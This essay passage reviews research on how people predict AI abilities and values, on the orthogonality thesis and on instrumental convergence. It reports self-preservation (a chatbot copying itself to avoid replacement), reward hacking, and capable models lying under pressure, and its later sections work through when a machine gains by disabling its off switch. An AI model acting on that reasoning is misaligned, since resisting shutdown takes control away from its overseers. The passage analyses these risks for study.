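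The weaker relationship for ChatGPT could mean that people projected only partly, or that they pictured ChatGPT as a person who is very good at maths. Consistent with the second explanation, Dreyfuss and Raux found that among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, estimates about people fell with difficulty at almost the same rate as the estimates about ChatGPT.

Participants also revised their beliefs roughly as the model predicts. They estimated ChatGPT's chances on a hard question, saw it succeed or fail on a different question, and then estimated again. Failures lowered their estimates more when the failed question was easy, and successes raised them more when the question was hard. The regressions imply that the effect differed between easy and hard questions by about 5 percentage points for failures and about 13 points for successes.

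The study's design may have encouraged projection, because participants tried to solve each question before estimating ChatGPT's chances and had just experienced how hard it was for a human. Someone who pastes a problem straight into a chatbot has less reason to think about how hard a human would find it.

### Mistakes that no person would make

People also seem to judge an AI's errors by how humanlike they are. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on a parenting website. Dewey matches each question to answers that staff have already checked, so when it goes wrong it usually gives good advice about something else. A parent who asked which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where in the car to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Both answers are useless, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

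The researchers found five pairs of real exchanges like this. In each pair, two users asked the same thing in different words and received answers that other parents rated as equally useless. Parents also rated how likely a reasonable human would be to misunderstand the question in the same way, and these ratings differed a lot between the two answers.

Then 905 current or expecting parents each read three useful answers from Dewey followed by two useless ones. About half saw the more understandable useless answers, and the rest saw the stranger ones. The strange errors lowered people's estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80 percent more than the understandable errors did, and lowered their trust by 75 percent more. At the end, 39 percent of those who saw strange errors asked for a link to the chatbot rather than to a list of articles, compared with 49 percent of the others.

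Over the next three weeks, 1.3 percent of the first group and 3.3 percent of the second used Dewey. Those are only about 6 and 15 people, so the choice of link is much better evidence than later use.

A baffling answer from a person suggests deeper confusion than a near miss does. But the chatbot Dewey has its own measure of similarity between texts, and an answer about baby food that seems baffling to a person may be a near miss by that measure. Dewey made both kinds of error, so its overall accuracy was the same whichever kind a parent saw.

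### When people choose the questions

Wrong expectations about what an AI can do matter most when people act on them. Dreyfuss and Raux cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 made highly trained consultants less productive when they misjudged whether it could do a task.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people use an LLM's answer to one question to predict how it will do on others. The researchers call this the human generalization function. In their survey, people estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then change their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 such judgements about questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, literature, law and reasoning puzzles.

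For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate, which limits the idea of a single ability. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people see ability in maths as closely related to ability in physics but not to ability in literature, so one ability may cover only a subject or a few neighbouring ones. Inferring good values from ability would be a further step.

People changed their minds in fairly predictable ways. The team trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict from the text of two questions whether someone would revise their estimate. Given one pair of questions that changed beliefs and one that did not, BERT would rate the first as more likely to do so about 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for a method that used only whether the LLM's earlier answer was right. BERT's predictions also suggest that wrong answers change people's minds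 more often than right ones. For instance, a correct answer to a basic question about colours does little to change people's confidence in an LLM's chemistry, but a wrong answer is more likely to change it.

Ordinary benchmarks miss the effect of these beliefs, because they test every model on the same questions. Vafa and colleagues instead define a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)), summed over all questions x

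Here f is the model, and t is 1 if its answer to x is correct and 0 if not. The term h(x | f) is the share of the model's work that consists of question x. Since people decide what to ask, h depends on what they believe about the model.

A more capable model can therefore give users more wrong answers. Suppose one LLM can do only arithmetic, and another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees the first fail at everything else will use it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. If she sees the second do multivariable calculus, she may reasonably assume that it can do the simpler kind too. If she then gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

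She still gets more correct answers from the second model, since it handles two subjects and the first only one. Whether she is worse off depends on how much a wrong answer harms her compared with no answer.

Vafa and colleagues included the harm from a model's mistakes in a score for how well people's expectations fit the model. If people believe that the model will answer a question correctly with probability b, the score for that question is b when the model is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong. A higher α puts more weight on mistakes, and corresponds to a user who relies on the model only when b is at least α / (1 + α). This threshold is 50 percent when α = 1 and 99 percent when α = 99.

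The team scored eight LLMs, using BERT's predictions in place of people's beliefs and adjusting the scores to run from 0 to 1. At the 50 percent threshold, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, scored lowest, at 0.466. At the 99 percent threshold, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, 0.392 to 0.379. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4's correct answers made people too confident about the questions it got wrong.

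The reversal is small and based on simulated beliefs about 500 sampled pairs of questions, so it is weaker evidence than the survey. GPT-4 is also long out of date. But the calculus example does not depend on any particular model, and it applies whenever an AI's abilities have gaps that people would not think to check for.

### Whether newer models find the same things hard

Dreyfuss and Raux's model assumes that tasks have an order of difficulty and that this order is the same for AI as for people. For LLMs, more recent work supports the first assumption better than the second.

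In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) estimated how hard the questions in six benchmarks were for LLMs, without using human judgements. For each benchmark, they gathered the results of more than 4,000 LLMs and applied the Rasch model, treating the LLMs as students taking an exam. They then tested LLMs from the Qwen3 family, which weren't used in the estimates, and found that accuracy fell steadily as estimated difficulty rose. A single difficulty scale based on other LLMs' results can therefore predict a new LLM's results quite well.

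But this scale correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade or expert ratings. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length in MATH, a benchmark of maths problems. The scale's correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in GSM8K, another maths benchmark, but −0.08 in MATH. However, many of these measures are only rough guides to what people find hard. For example, a question from a higher school grade is not necessarily one that more people get wrong.

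Studies that compare LLMs with people's actual answers find more agreement, but with some exceptions. In *The Shared Word* (2026), which tested LLMs on Dutch word puzzles, the models generally did better on puzzles that more people solved. Aya Expanse 32B, a mid-sized LLM, solved 47 percent of the puzzles for which all three human judgements were correct and only 18 percent of the 43 for which none were. GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger LLM, solved 72.5 percent of those 43. The researchers examined these puzzles but found no single reason for its success.

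LLMs also fail some items that most people find easy. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a moderate match between people and LLMs in which word puzzles were hard, but the LLMs missed the word "loll" 98 percent of the time, although 83 percent of people found it. Puzzle difficulty also seemed to match more closely among the LLMs than between any of them and people. *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) describes a Japanese quiz question whose answer was "lantern". Two thirds of people got it right, but GPT-4o often answered "torch".

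People and LLMs can also have trouble with the same task for different reasons. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) combined studies in which LLMs marked short answers written by students. Agreement among human markers did not reliably predict how well an LLM would agree with them. Human markers tend to disagree when an answer is ambiguous or the marking rules are vague, whereas an LLM may make mistakes because of a child's spelling or the way its software splits words into pieces.

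Even the scale based on LLMs is only approximate, since strong models can fail in unusual places. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) tested 12 recent LLMs on common-sense questions that contain a trap. The question in the title seems to be about distance, but someone who walks there will arrive without the car. The weaker open-weight LLMs tended to fail on the same questions, while the five pairs of models whose failures overlapped least all included Claude Opus 4.7. A user who knows where one model tends to fail therefore can't count on another to fail in the same places.

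These studies use different tasks and measures of difficulty, so they do not settle whether the mismatch is shrinking as models improve. *The Shared Word* suggests that one part of it may grow: as LLMs get stronger, a task being hard for people becomes a less reliable sign that an LLM will fail at it.

LLMs are also not good at describing how what they find hard differs from what people find hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger LLMs agreed more with one another about which questions students would find hard, but their estimates did not match students' actual difficulties any better. Like many people, the LLMs could not set aside what they knew when imagining a struggling student. The study only tried direct instructions, and examples of real students' errors might have helped.

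### Whether users learn the pattern

People quickly learn how good an AI is overall. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) describes a January 2023 experiment in which 203 people answered sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of a teammate, who was either another person or an AI with similar accuracy on each topic.

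Participants who received no feedback expected the AI to beat them by 3 points out of 12, and a human teammate to beat them by only 0.8. Participants also expected the AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic than a person's. Those who saw the real scores adjusted their estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that.

People can learn an AI's average performance more easily than an unfamiliar pattern of strengths. Dreyfuss and Raux show mathematically that someone who judges an AI entirely by what people find hard will never settle on using it for hard tasks and people for easy ones, even when that would work best. If she saw the AI beat people on the hard tasks, she would conclude that it had more ability and must be better at the easy ones too. So she would end up using it for everything or for nothing. If she used it for nothing, she would stop seeing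 results that might change her mind.

They tested this with a delegation game. Participants gave each of 60 maths problems to either a person or an AI and saw whether their choice had succeeded. People solved 78 percent of the easy problems and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66 percent of both. For half of the participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the rest, it was a "black box" described without human references.

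At the end, everyone chose who should do ten more problems of each type. Of those who had worked with Morgan, 34 percent assigned it all the problems, compared with 15 percent of those who had worked with the black box. The best choice was to use the AI only for hard problems, which 55 percent of the Morgan group chose, compared with 73 percent of the black box group. Presenting the AI as more human therefore seems to have made its real pattern of abilities harder to see.

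That last result came from only 117 people, and an earlier sample of 309 did not show it. The earlier participants were less likely to give everything to the AI when it was a black box, but no more likely to make the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think that many of these participants had misjudged which problems people would find hard, so they labelled the two types of problem as grade school and high school level for the second sample.

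More than half of the second sample's Morgan group still found the best choice, so projection did not prevent them from learning. Giving every problem to the AI was also a fairly small mistake, since it would produce about 13 correct answers out of 20 on average, compared with 14 for the best choice and 10 for using only people. But the game sorted the problems by type and immediately reported every success and failure, whereas someone who uses a chatbot at work has to sort the tasks herself and may never find out that an answer was wrong.

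### Human difficulty as a first guess

A typical user knows little about how an AI works or whether her task resembles anything in its training, but she knows a great deal about what people find hard. It is natural for her to start from that knowledge, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that projecting human difficulty onto AI is irrational.

They support this with a simple model of λ, the weight on human difficulty. The user has some impression of how hard a task is for the AI, but the impression is unreliable. She combines it with a prior expectation that the task is about as hard for the AI as for a person. If s is the typical error in her impression, and h is how far she thinks AI difficulty tends to depart from human difficulty, the best weight is

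λ = s² / (s² + h²)

She should put 80 percent of the weight on human difficulty when s is twice h, and 20 percent when s is half of h. A newcomer has a large s, so she should rely heavily on what she knows about people. As she gains experience with a task, s shrinks and she should give human difficulty less weight.

She could instead ignore human difficulty and learn about each task separately. She would avoid false assumptions about which tasks go together, but she would take much longer to learn what the AI can do and might miss out on useful help in the meantime.

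This seems right as a defence of where people start, but it depends on h. People who think that AI difficulty closely follows human difficulty will have a small h, so they will keep trusting the human order even after the evidence contradicts it. Words like "loll" and the puzzles that GPT-5.6 Sol solved are reasons to make h fairly large. A user with a larger h would not dismiss an AI for one silly mistake, and she would still check its easy steps after it had done something impressive, at least when an error would be serious.

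We sometimes need to make the same correction when judging people. Dreyfuss and Raux give the example of someone who makes basic grammatical mistakes in a second language. A native speaker may think the person is poorly educated, because the same mistakes would suggest that in another native speaker, but what counts as basic depends on a person's first language.

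## Inferring that a smarter AI is a more moral one

People want to know whether a stranger means them harm and whether he is able to do it. Social psychologists accordingly find that impressions of others vary mainly along two dimensions, morality (or warmth) and competence. People know that someone can be competent and immoral, but their impression of one trait still tends to affect their impression of the other. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) asked whether people likewise expect an AI to have better values because it is more intelligent. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on how intelligence and goals are related, which philosophers were debating well before LLMs existed.

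### The orthogonality thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued in *The Superintelligent Will* that "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle be combined with "more or less any final goal". He called this the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. For example, an agent could be far more intelligent than any human and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

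Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, says that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants above all to be less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent that needs twenty years to check what its goal is can't do much to achieve it. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complex to use, and claims that highly intelligent agents could exist with more or less any other goal.

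Armstrong supports this by pointing out that anyone who denies it must believe there is some goal that no highly capable system could have, whatever its design. They must also believe that a society that badly wanted to build a system with that goal would fail even with a million years and enormous resources, and that no training or evolution could produce one. That is very hard to believe of a goal like counting sand. In some designs the planning is separate from the target, so a programmer could swap one target for another. Many AI systems aren't built like that, but one workable design is enough to show that a highly capable system could have such a goal.

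The orthogonality thesis doesn't predict which agents people will build, so intelligence and good values could still be strongly correlated among real AI systems. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay addressed to the effective altruism community, criticizes people for moving from the claim that a clever AI could have bad goals to the claim that its intelligence is no evidence about its goals.

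The essay also gives reasons to expect a correlation. Nearly all developers want an AI whose motives are compatible with human life, and building one may not be much harder than building any other kind. Copying evolved brains might also be the easiest route to advanced AI, and the copies would have similar motives to the originals. Bostrom says that an upload might inherit the motives of the person it copies, although the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. Armstrong thinks the thesis is mainly a warning to designers that intelligence won't guarantee good goals, so they will have to work on the goals as well.

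### Whether moral knowledge would motivate an AI

Some philosophers have thought that reason alone leads to morality. Socrates argued that nobody does wrong knowingly. Alan Gewirth argued in 1978 that every agent, to be consistent, must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being. If either is right, a sufficiently intelligent machine might work out that it should not harm people and act accordingly.

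In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) discusses a version of this argument that he takes from Olle Häggström. It assumes that there are objective moral truths and that we can know them, so an AI much more intelligent than us would know them too. It also assumes moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. It seems to follow that the AI would be motivated to act morally.

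These premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 percent of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards the view that there are moral truths of this kind, and 41 percent accepted or leaned towards internalism. Fewer probably hold both views, because Dung thinks people who believe in objective moral truths are less likely to be internalists.

Dung's answer relies on amoralists, who understand morality very well, and might even teach it, but feel no motivation to act on it. Internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist. They say that when an amoralist calls killing wrong, she isn't making a genuine moral judgement. So if an AI said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone, internalism would imply only that the AI hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong. This reply seems sound, because internalism is a view about what counts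 as a moral judgement and doesn't imply that an intelligent machine will make any.

The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to what matters ethically may be so closely tied to learning to respond to evidence that nobody could easily remove the first ability from a highly intelligent system without damaging the second. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as support. Dung replies that this would give an AI moral understanding without necessarily making it care about morality. An AI whose only goal was to make paperclips could write excellent ethics papers and still have no reason to change that goal, since changing it would probably lead to fewer paperclips.

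Dung gives two reasons to doubt that machines would reconsider their deepest goals the way people do. The first is that people don't revise their final goals either, if only basic drives count, such as those for food and oxygen. The second is that machines may get their goals differently from us. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward and the system learns to maximize it. This can make a system very good at earning pointless rewards. Some game-playing systems, for example, have learned to go in circles collecting points instead of playing the game. Dung leaves open whether just any reward could also teach a system to do a wide range of complex tasks in the real world. If not, advanced abilities would put some limits on a system's goals.

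*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence and values as highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, and what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is a good reason to expect intelligence and values to be linked in animals, but a much weaker reason to expect a clever AI to be moral. An organism's needs are not the same as moral values, and many animals meet their needs by eating other animals.

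### OmegaAI and Tom

Most people have never heard of the orthogonality thesis, but they may still have views about what it denies. Myers and Everett ran nine studies with about 3,900 people in the UK, recruited online. The studies were preregistered (their plans were recorded beforehand) and used vignettes, short descriptions of a case that people read and then judge. Four pilot studies were about AI alone, while the five main studies compared a hypothetical AI called OmegaAI with a man called Tom.

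In Study 1a, participants read about either an AI called OmegaAI or a man called Tom. The description said that experts had tested the AI or man and found either extremely high or very low intelligence, but it didn't mention morals. Participants then rated how moral they expected the AI or man to be, from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.55 for the unintelligent OmegaAI and 3.49 for the intelligent one, compared with 4.25 for the unintelligent Tom and 4.85 for the intelligent one. Other participants read about high or low morality instead and rated intelligence. They expected the more moral AI or man to be more intelligent.

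In Study 1b, people rated the same agent before and after its intelligence suddenly rose, which makes it less likely that they rated a smarter AI as more moral because they assumed a more careful company had made it. They first read about and rated either OmegaAI or Tom, described as having very low intelligence. They then learned that a breakthrough had quickly made the agent extremely intelligent, through machine learning for OmegaAI and a pill for Tom. OmegaAI's morality rating rose from 2.43 to 3.54, and Tom's from 3.99 to 4.22.

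In both studies, participants rated the intelligent OmegaAI as less moral than the average person.

### Understanding morality and caring about it

In these ratings, "moral" could mean understanding moral norms (moral competence) or caring about following them (moral motivation). It is reasonable to expect more competence from a more intelligent AI, and the orthogonality thesis allows for that. Expecting more motivation is much harder to justify, since even a con artist has to know what people regard as fair.

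Studies 1a and 1b used a single question about morality, so they couldn't separate moral competence from moral motivation. Myers and Everett asked three questions about each in Studies 2a and 2b. For competence, participants rated how well OmegaAI or Tom knew moral norms, could predict good and bad outcomes, and could explain why an action was right or wrong. For motivation, they rated concern about avoiding harm, motivation to help others, and fairness. Myers and Everett also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever those are, a definition close to Bostrom's.

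In Study 2b, 362 people gave ratings before and after a sudden rise in intelligence.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | OmegaAI before | OmegaAI after | Tom before | Tom after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 2.22 | 4.73 | 3.22 | 5.63 |
| Moral motivation | 2.76 | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.78 |
| Trustworthiness | 2.48 | 4.52 | 4.29 | 4.48 |
| Danger | 4.68 | 4.31 | 3.33 | 3.87 |

Competence rose by about the same amount for OmegaAI and Tom, but motivation rose more for OmegaAI (d = 1.07) than for Tom (d = 0.56). The effect size d here is the average change divided by how much the change varied from person to person.

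Myers and Everett suggest that people see morality as natural in humans, so Tom doesn't need to be clever to have it, whereas an AI would have to work it out. This fits the finding that even a very unintelligent Tom got a middling score for motivation. But a very simple AI might also score low because people think it is too simple to care about anything. Part of the rise in OmegaAI's score could then come from people starting to see it as an agent at all.

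People clearly expect intelligence to bring moral motivation, but the evidence that they expect this more of an AI (OmegaAI) than of a person (Tom) is less consistent. In Study 2a, separate groups judged the low- and high-intelligence versions. Higher intelligence raised perceived motivation by 1.26 points for OmegaAI and 0.86 for Tom, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In Study 3, 365 people used a slider from −50 to 50 to say how much the rise in intelligence would change each trait. They expected moral motivation to increase by about 14 points for OmegaAI and 12 for Tom, which again is not a reliable difference.

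One possible explanation is a halo effect, in which one good quality makes everything else about someone look better. Myers and Everett think this can't fully explain the results, because intelligence raised perceived moral competence more than perceived moral motivation, and because the effects differed between OmegaAI and Tom. Participants might also have assumed that OmegaAI's developers were ethical and would make it behave well, but that doesn't explain the results for Tom, and the stories attributed the change to a breakthrough in intelligence alone. Projection from beliefs about humans remains a plausible explanation, but the studies did not test it directly.

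### Trust and danger

People trusted a more intelligent AI more in every study except Pilot C, where trust in OmegaAI fell slightly, from 3.82 to 3.64, when it became superintelligent. In Study 2b, the rise in intelligence greatly increased trust in OmegaAI but made no clear difference to trust in Tom.

Study 3 suggests that people care most about motivation. Those who expected moral motivation to increase more also expected trustworthiness to increase more. Among people who expected the same change in motivation, those who expected more moral competence expected slightly less trustworthiness. This makes some sense, since someone who understands morality better without caring more about it may be better at manipulating others.

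A more intelligent AI seemed more dangerous in Pilots A, C and D and in Study 3, about equally dangerous in Studies 1a, 1b and 2a, and slightly less dangerous in Pilot B and Study 2b. Myers and Everett think two effects compete, because intelligence makes an AI more capable of harm but also makes people expect it to have better motives.

The stories participants read probably affected their ratings too. In Pilot A, participants who read that AI would soon surpass humans rated its danger at 5.08, compared with 4.05 among those who read that it could not do so in the near future. In Pilot B, the intelligent OmegaAI had found a promising vaccine, and people rated it a little less dangerous than a version that had failed to find one. But Studies 2b and 3 both described a sudden leap in intelligence, and the results differed with how people were asked about danger. When they rated it before and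 after the leap, their ratings of OmegaAI fell slightly. When they estimated the change directly, they expected an increase of about 13 points on the slider. The statistical evidence for the fall is very weak, so it doesn't show that superintelligence reassures people.

Myers and Everett worry that people look for danger mainly in agents that want to hurt them, and expect an intelligent agent not to want that. But an AI could be dangerous without malice, for instance if it had an odd goal and resisted being switched off because that would interfere with the goal.

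Participants only read about OmegaAI and never had to rely on it, and the stories did not say how it worked. People might reason differently about a chatbot they talk to every day, and the results may not carry over to other countries. How familiar participants were with AI generally made little difference.

### Whether more capable AI systems behave better

People could be right to expect better values from more intelligent AI, even if intelligence doesn't guarantee them. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of LLMs on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a project that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the number of people, their ages and whether they were crossing legally. Takemoto estimated how much each factor influenced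 an LLM's choices and measured how far the result was from the human pattern. Larger models were closer, roughly following

D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where D is the distance from human preferences and S is the model's size. A model ten times as large is therefore about 21 percent closer, since 10^(−0.10) is about 0.79.

This correlation is real, but it is about judgements. Choosing as people do in imaginary crashes shows that a model can reproduce human moral preferences, which is a kind of moral competence. But not every human preference is a good one, and the nine factors include social status and physical fitness. An earlier study, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), found that many LLMs shared the basic preferences for saving more lives and saving humans over animals, but some reversed other human priorities.

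AI models can behave worse as they become more capable. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) tested whether LLMs lie when pressured to do so. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to know more facts, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but to be less honest, with a correlation of −0.60. These models are old now, and honesty is only one part of good conduct, but the results show that knowledge and honesty don't have to improve together.

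A capable AI could also fail without having bad values. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates errors that an AI makes consistently from errors that vary when it tries the same task again. A consistent error could come from pursuing the wrong goal, while one that varies looks more like incoherence. Larger models' errors varied more in some experiments and less in others. People who imagine a superintelligent AI as either a saint or a villain are assuming that it would behave consistently, which it may not.

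Myers and Everett accept that more capable deployed models tend to match human moral judgements better, but credit this largely to safety training, such as rewarding answers that people approve of and testing models for harmful behaviour. Takemoto's results don't settle whether they are right. Nearly all the models had been trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, so Takemoto couldn't measure the effect of size without that training. Release date made no difference once Takemoto took size into account, so there was no sign that newer training methods helped, but 95 percent of the models came out within two years of each other. Size probably does help a model learn what people consider right, though training may determine whether it acts on that knowledge.

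If smarter AIs behave better mainly because of safety training, people who believe that a smarter AI is a more moral one are right for the wrong reason. They are like someone who notices that newer cars are safer and credits their more powerful engines, when the real causes are airbags and crash tests. She will usually pick safe cars, but she will misjudge a powerful car without airbags. Judging an AI's morals by its intelligence works only while developers who make capable models also train them to behave well. It would fail for a capable model that a company had released without safety training, or whose safety training somebody had later removed. Competition could also push companies to spend less on safety training.

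Myers and Everett add that if voters and politicians think smarter AI is automatically safer, they may stop asking for the safety work that has made this belief roughly true.

They also argue that current training makes a system behave as if it cares about people, without giving it any real concern for them. That conclusion may be premature, since nobody has shown that training could never produce something that works like concern. If the good behaviour continues in situations unlike those in training, treating the AI as morally motivated will predict its behaviour correctly, whether or not it really cares.

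### Intelligence and violence in people

Some people reject the orthogonality thesis, or at least its practical importance, because more intelligent humans commit fewer violent crimes. *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime Caused by Family-Level Confounders?* (Frisell, Pawitan and Långström, 2012) documents this correlation by linking the military test scores of 700,514 Swedish men to their criminal records. In the subset of brothers it compared, men with no violent conviction averaged 5.2 on a nine-point scale of cognitive ability, and those with at least one averaged 3.8.

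Part of this link comes from family background. When Frisell and colleagues compared full brothers with each other, the link was about half as strong (a regression coefficient of −0.10 rather than −0.19). Errors in the test could explain some of the drop but probably not all of it. The remaining link might be an effect of intelligence, although the data cover only convictions, which intelligent offenders may avoid more often.

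*People who engage in impulsive violence tend to have lower IQ scores* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 131 studies. The correlations between intelligence and aggression ranged from −0.09 to −0.20, so differences in intelligence account for only about 1 to 4 percent of the differences in aggression. Lower intelligence was linked mainly to impulsive violence, in response to frustration or a threat. The researchers suggest that people with weaker verbal and problem-solving skills have fewer ways to handle stress and settle conflicts peacefully.

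This explanation gives little support to conclusions about AI. It applies to an agent that lashes out in frustration when it can't find a better solution, and we would need separate evidence that an AI is like that. The harm that Bostrom and Armstrong have in mind is closer to planned violence, where an agent hurts people because doing so serves its goal. Better planning would make an AI with such a goal more effective.

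Humans also have much the same basic needs, whatever their intelligence. Bostrom describes human minds as a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. An intelligent person usually wants ordinary things, such as comfort, friends and respect, and can often get them more easily without violence. The Swedish data therefore show what happens when intelligence varies among agents with broadly human motives, which an AI may not have. Even among humans, some intelligent people act immorally. Armstrong points out that scientists have ranged from humanitarians like Darwin to Shirō Ishii, whom he lists among those who did evil things.

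The human correlation would be more relevant to a mind upload, which would start with a particular person's motives and possibly their temper. But it is a weak correlation across many people, so it would be little help in predicting how any one upload would behave. It also comes from people within the normal range of intelligence, so we can't use it to predict the behavior of an upload made far more intelligent than any human has ever been.

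## Whether AI systems would want to survive and gain power

Many people who worry about advanced AI expect it to resist being switched off and to gather money, computers or influence. They have two different arguments for this, which are easy to confuse. One is that people fear death and enjoy status, so a clever enough machine will too. The other, called instrumental convergence, is that many different final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as staying switched on, even if it has no feelings about death or status.

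Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has compared AI systems' desire to survive with ours and has also explained it as a means to other goals. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* describes a July 2025 lecture in which he talked about a chatbot that had copied itself to another server after learning that researchers would replace it. "They want to survive like we do," he concluded. When the magazine asked whether the chatbot had a survival instinct, he said that any agent intelligent enough to create subgoals will realise that it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. This differs from the human desire to survive, because most people would still want to live if they had no tasks left to finish.

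### Consulting our own motives

People fear death because they descend from animals that avoided it long enough to reproduce. An upload would probably share this fear, because it would be a copy of the brain that produces the fear. A chess program has nothing comparable. An LLM can write convincingly about the fear of death, but that alone doesn't show that it feels this fear.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned that people predict what an AI will want from their own motives, usually without noticing. His example was old science fiction magazine covers showing a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. An alien with a separate evolutionary history would have no reason to find her attractive. The artist probably treated attractiveness as a property of the woman, without thinking about the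 alien's tastes.

Reasoning about AI by analogy with human minds can make people too frightened or not frightened enough. Someone who would hate taking orders all day may expect a robot to rebel, while someone who would never hurt anyone over a trivial task may assume that no intelligent machine would either. Yudkowsky thought that an AI could kill people without hating them, because it had another use for the atoms they are made of. So showing that a machine has no anger or ambition isn't enough to show that it is safe.

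### Survival as a means to an end

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out the argument from means and ends in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in the same paper as the orthogonality thesis. Suppose a machine will succeed at a task with probability 0.9 if it stays on, but there is a 0.3 chance that someone will switch it off first. Its overall chance of success is 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Disabling the switch without any risk would raise that to 0.9, a gain of 0.27 whether the task is curing a disease or counting sand.

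Trying to disable the switch could also backfire. Suppose that people might catch the machine in the attempt and turn it off at once.

| What the machine does | Chance that the task succeeds |
|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 |
| Disables the switch at no risk | 0.90 |
| Tries, with a 20 percent chance of getting caught | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |
| Tries, with a 50 percent chance of getting caught | 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 |

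Suppose a machine has a 30 percent chance of being switched off if it does nothing, and will certainly be switched off if caught disabling its off switch. It should try to disable the switch only if its chance of getting caught is below 30 percent. A weak machine might therefore leave the switch alone, while a more capable one with the same goal disables it.

Similar reasoning applies to power. If extra computers or money would raise a machine's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.95, it has a reason to acquire them, as long as the benefit outweighs the drawbacks.

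The argument makes several assumptions about the machine:

- It has a goal that lasts. A program that cares only about its current chess move has no use for the future.
- It knows that there is a switch and that someone may use it.
- It is able to do something about this.
- It has no other aim that favours letting people switch it off. For example, if overriding its operators counted as a loss of 0.3, disabling the switch would be worth only 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and it would do better to leave the switch alone.

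Alex Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in a broad class of simplified environments, keeping options open is best for most goals, and this usually means staying on. As a rough illustration, suppose a machine can reach three outcomes if it stays on and one if it is off. If each of the four is equally likely to be its favourite, it will prefer to stay on three times out of four. A reader raised Turner's result in a discussion at Human Progress, which published an essay against instrumental convergence.

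"Most" here means most mathematically possible goals. Developers don't pick goals at random, so we can't use the theorem to estimate how likely a real AI is to resist shutdown. It does suggest that developers can't count on getting a harmless goal by luck.

The two arguments also lead to different predictions. A machine that feared death would resist shutdown even after finishing its work, or when an equally good replacement was ready to take over. A machine that valued survival only as a means to its goal would have no reason to resist in either case, and it would accept being destroyed if that served the goal.

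The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo described to Quanta Magazine what an AI that really cared about its own existence might be like. It would need something like a body, with interdependent parts that it had to keep working. It would make a poor servant, because if asked to go to Mars, it might answer that the trip was too risky and that the person asking should go instead. Di Paolo holds that survival has to be such a system's core goal, not a subgoal. He may be right about what caring requires, but a machine could disable its off switch to finish a task without caring about its existence in his sense.

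### Whether the argument depends on biology

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Why HAL 9000 Feared Death (and Real AIs Don’t)*, thinks that even the argument from means and ends borrows from biology, though he grants that it doesn't require malice or emotion. In the full essay at Human Progress, he objects that people who use the argument rely on an ambiguity in the word "goal".

Animals keep the same goals from one situation to the next and resist attempts to change them, because natural selection favoured those that did. Until recently, every goal-directed agent we knew had evolved, so we naturally expect artificial ones to have the same kind of goals. But a chess program's goal covers only one game, or even one move, and the program doesn't resist being rebooted even when it is about to win.

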